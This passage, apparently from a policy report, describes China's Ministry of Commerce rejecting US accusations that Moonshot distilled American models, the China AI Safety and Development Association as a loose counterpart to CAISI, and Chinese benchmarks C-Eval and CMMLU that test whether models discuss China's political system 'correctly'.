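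The Chinese government responded more forcefully after Kratsios accused Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said the American charges lacked evidence and amounted to "a double standard", since many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It did not name any of those companies. Beijing also called the threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", DW reported.

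China has no close equivalent of CAISI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), CAISI's counterpart in international meetings, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions rather than a separate state agency, and it represents China abroad and advises the government.

Chinese developers have political tests of their own. China Media Project (2025) examined C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese benchmarks on which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent report their scores. The benchmarks' creators wanted to correct the bias of English-language tests towards Western languages and values. Some questions check whether a model can discuss China's political system "correctly", so CAISI's test could penalise an answer that these benchmarks reward.
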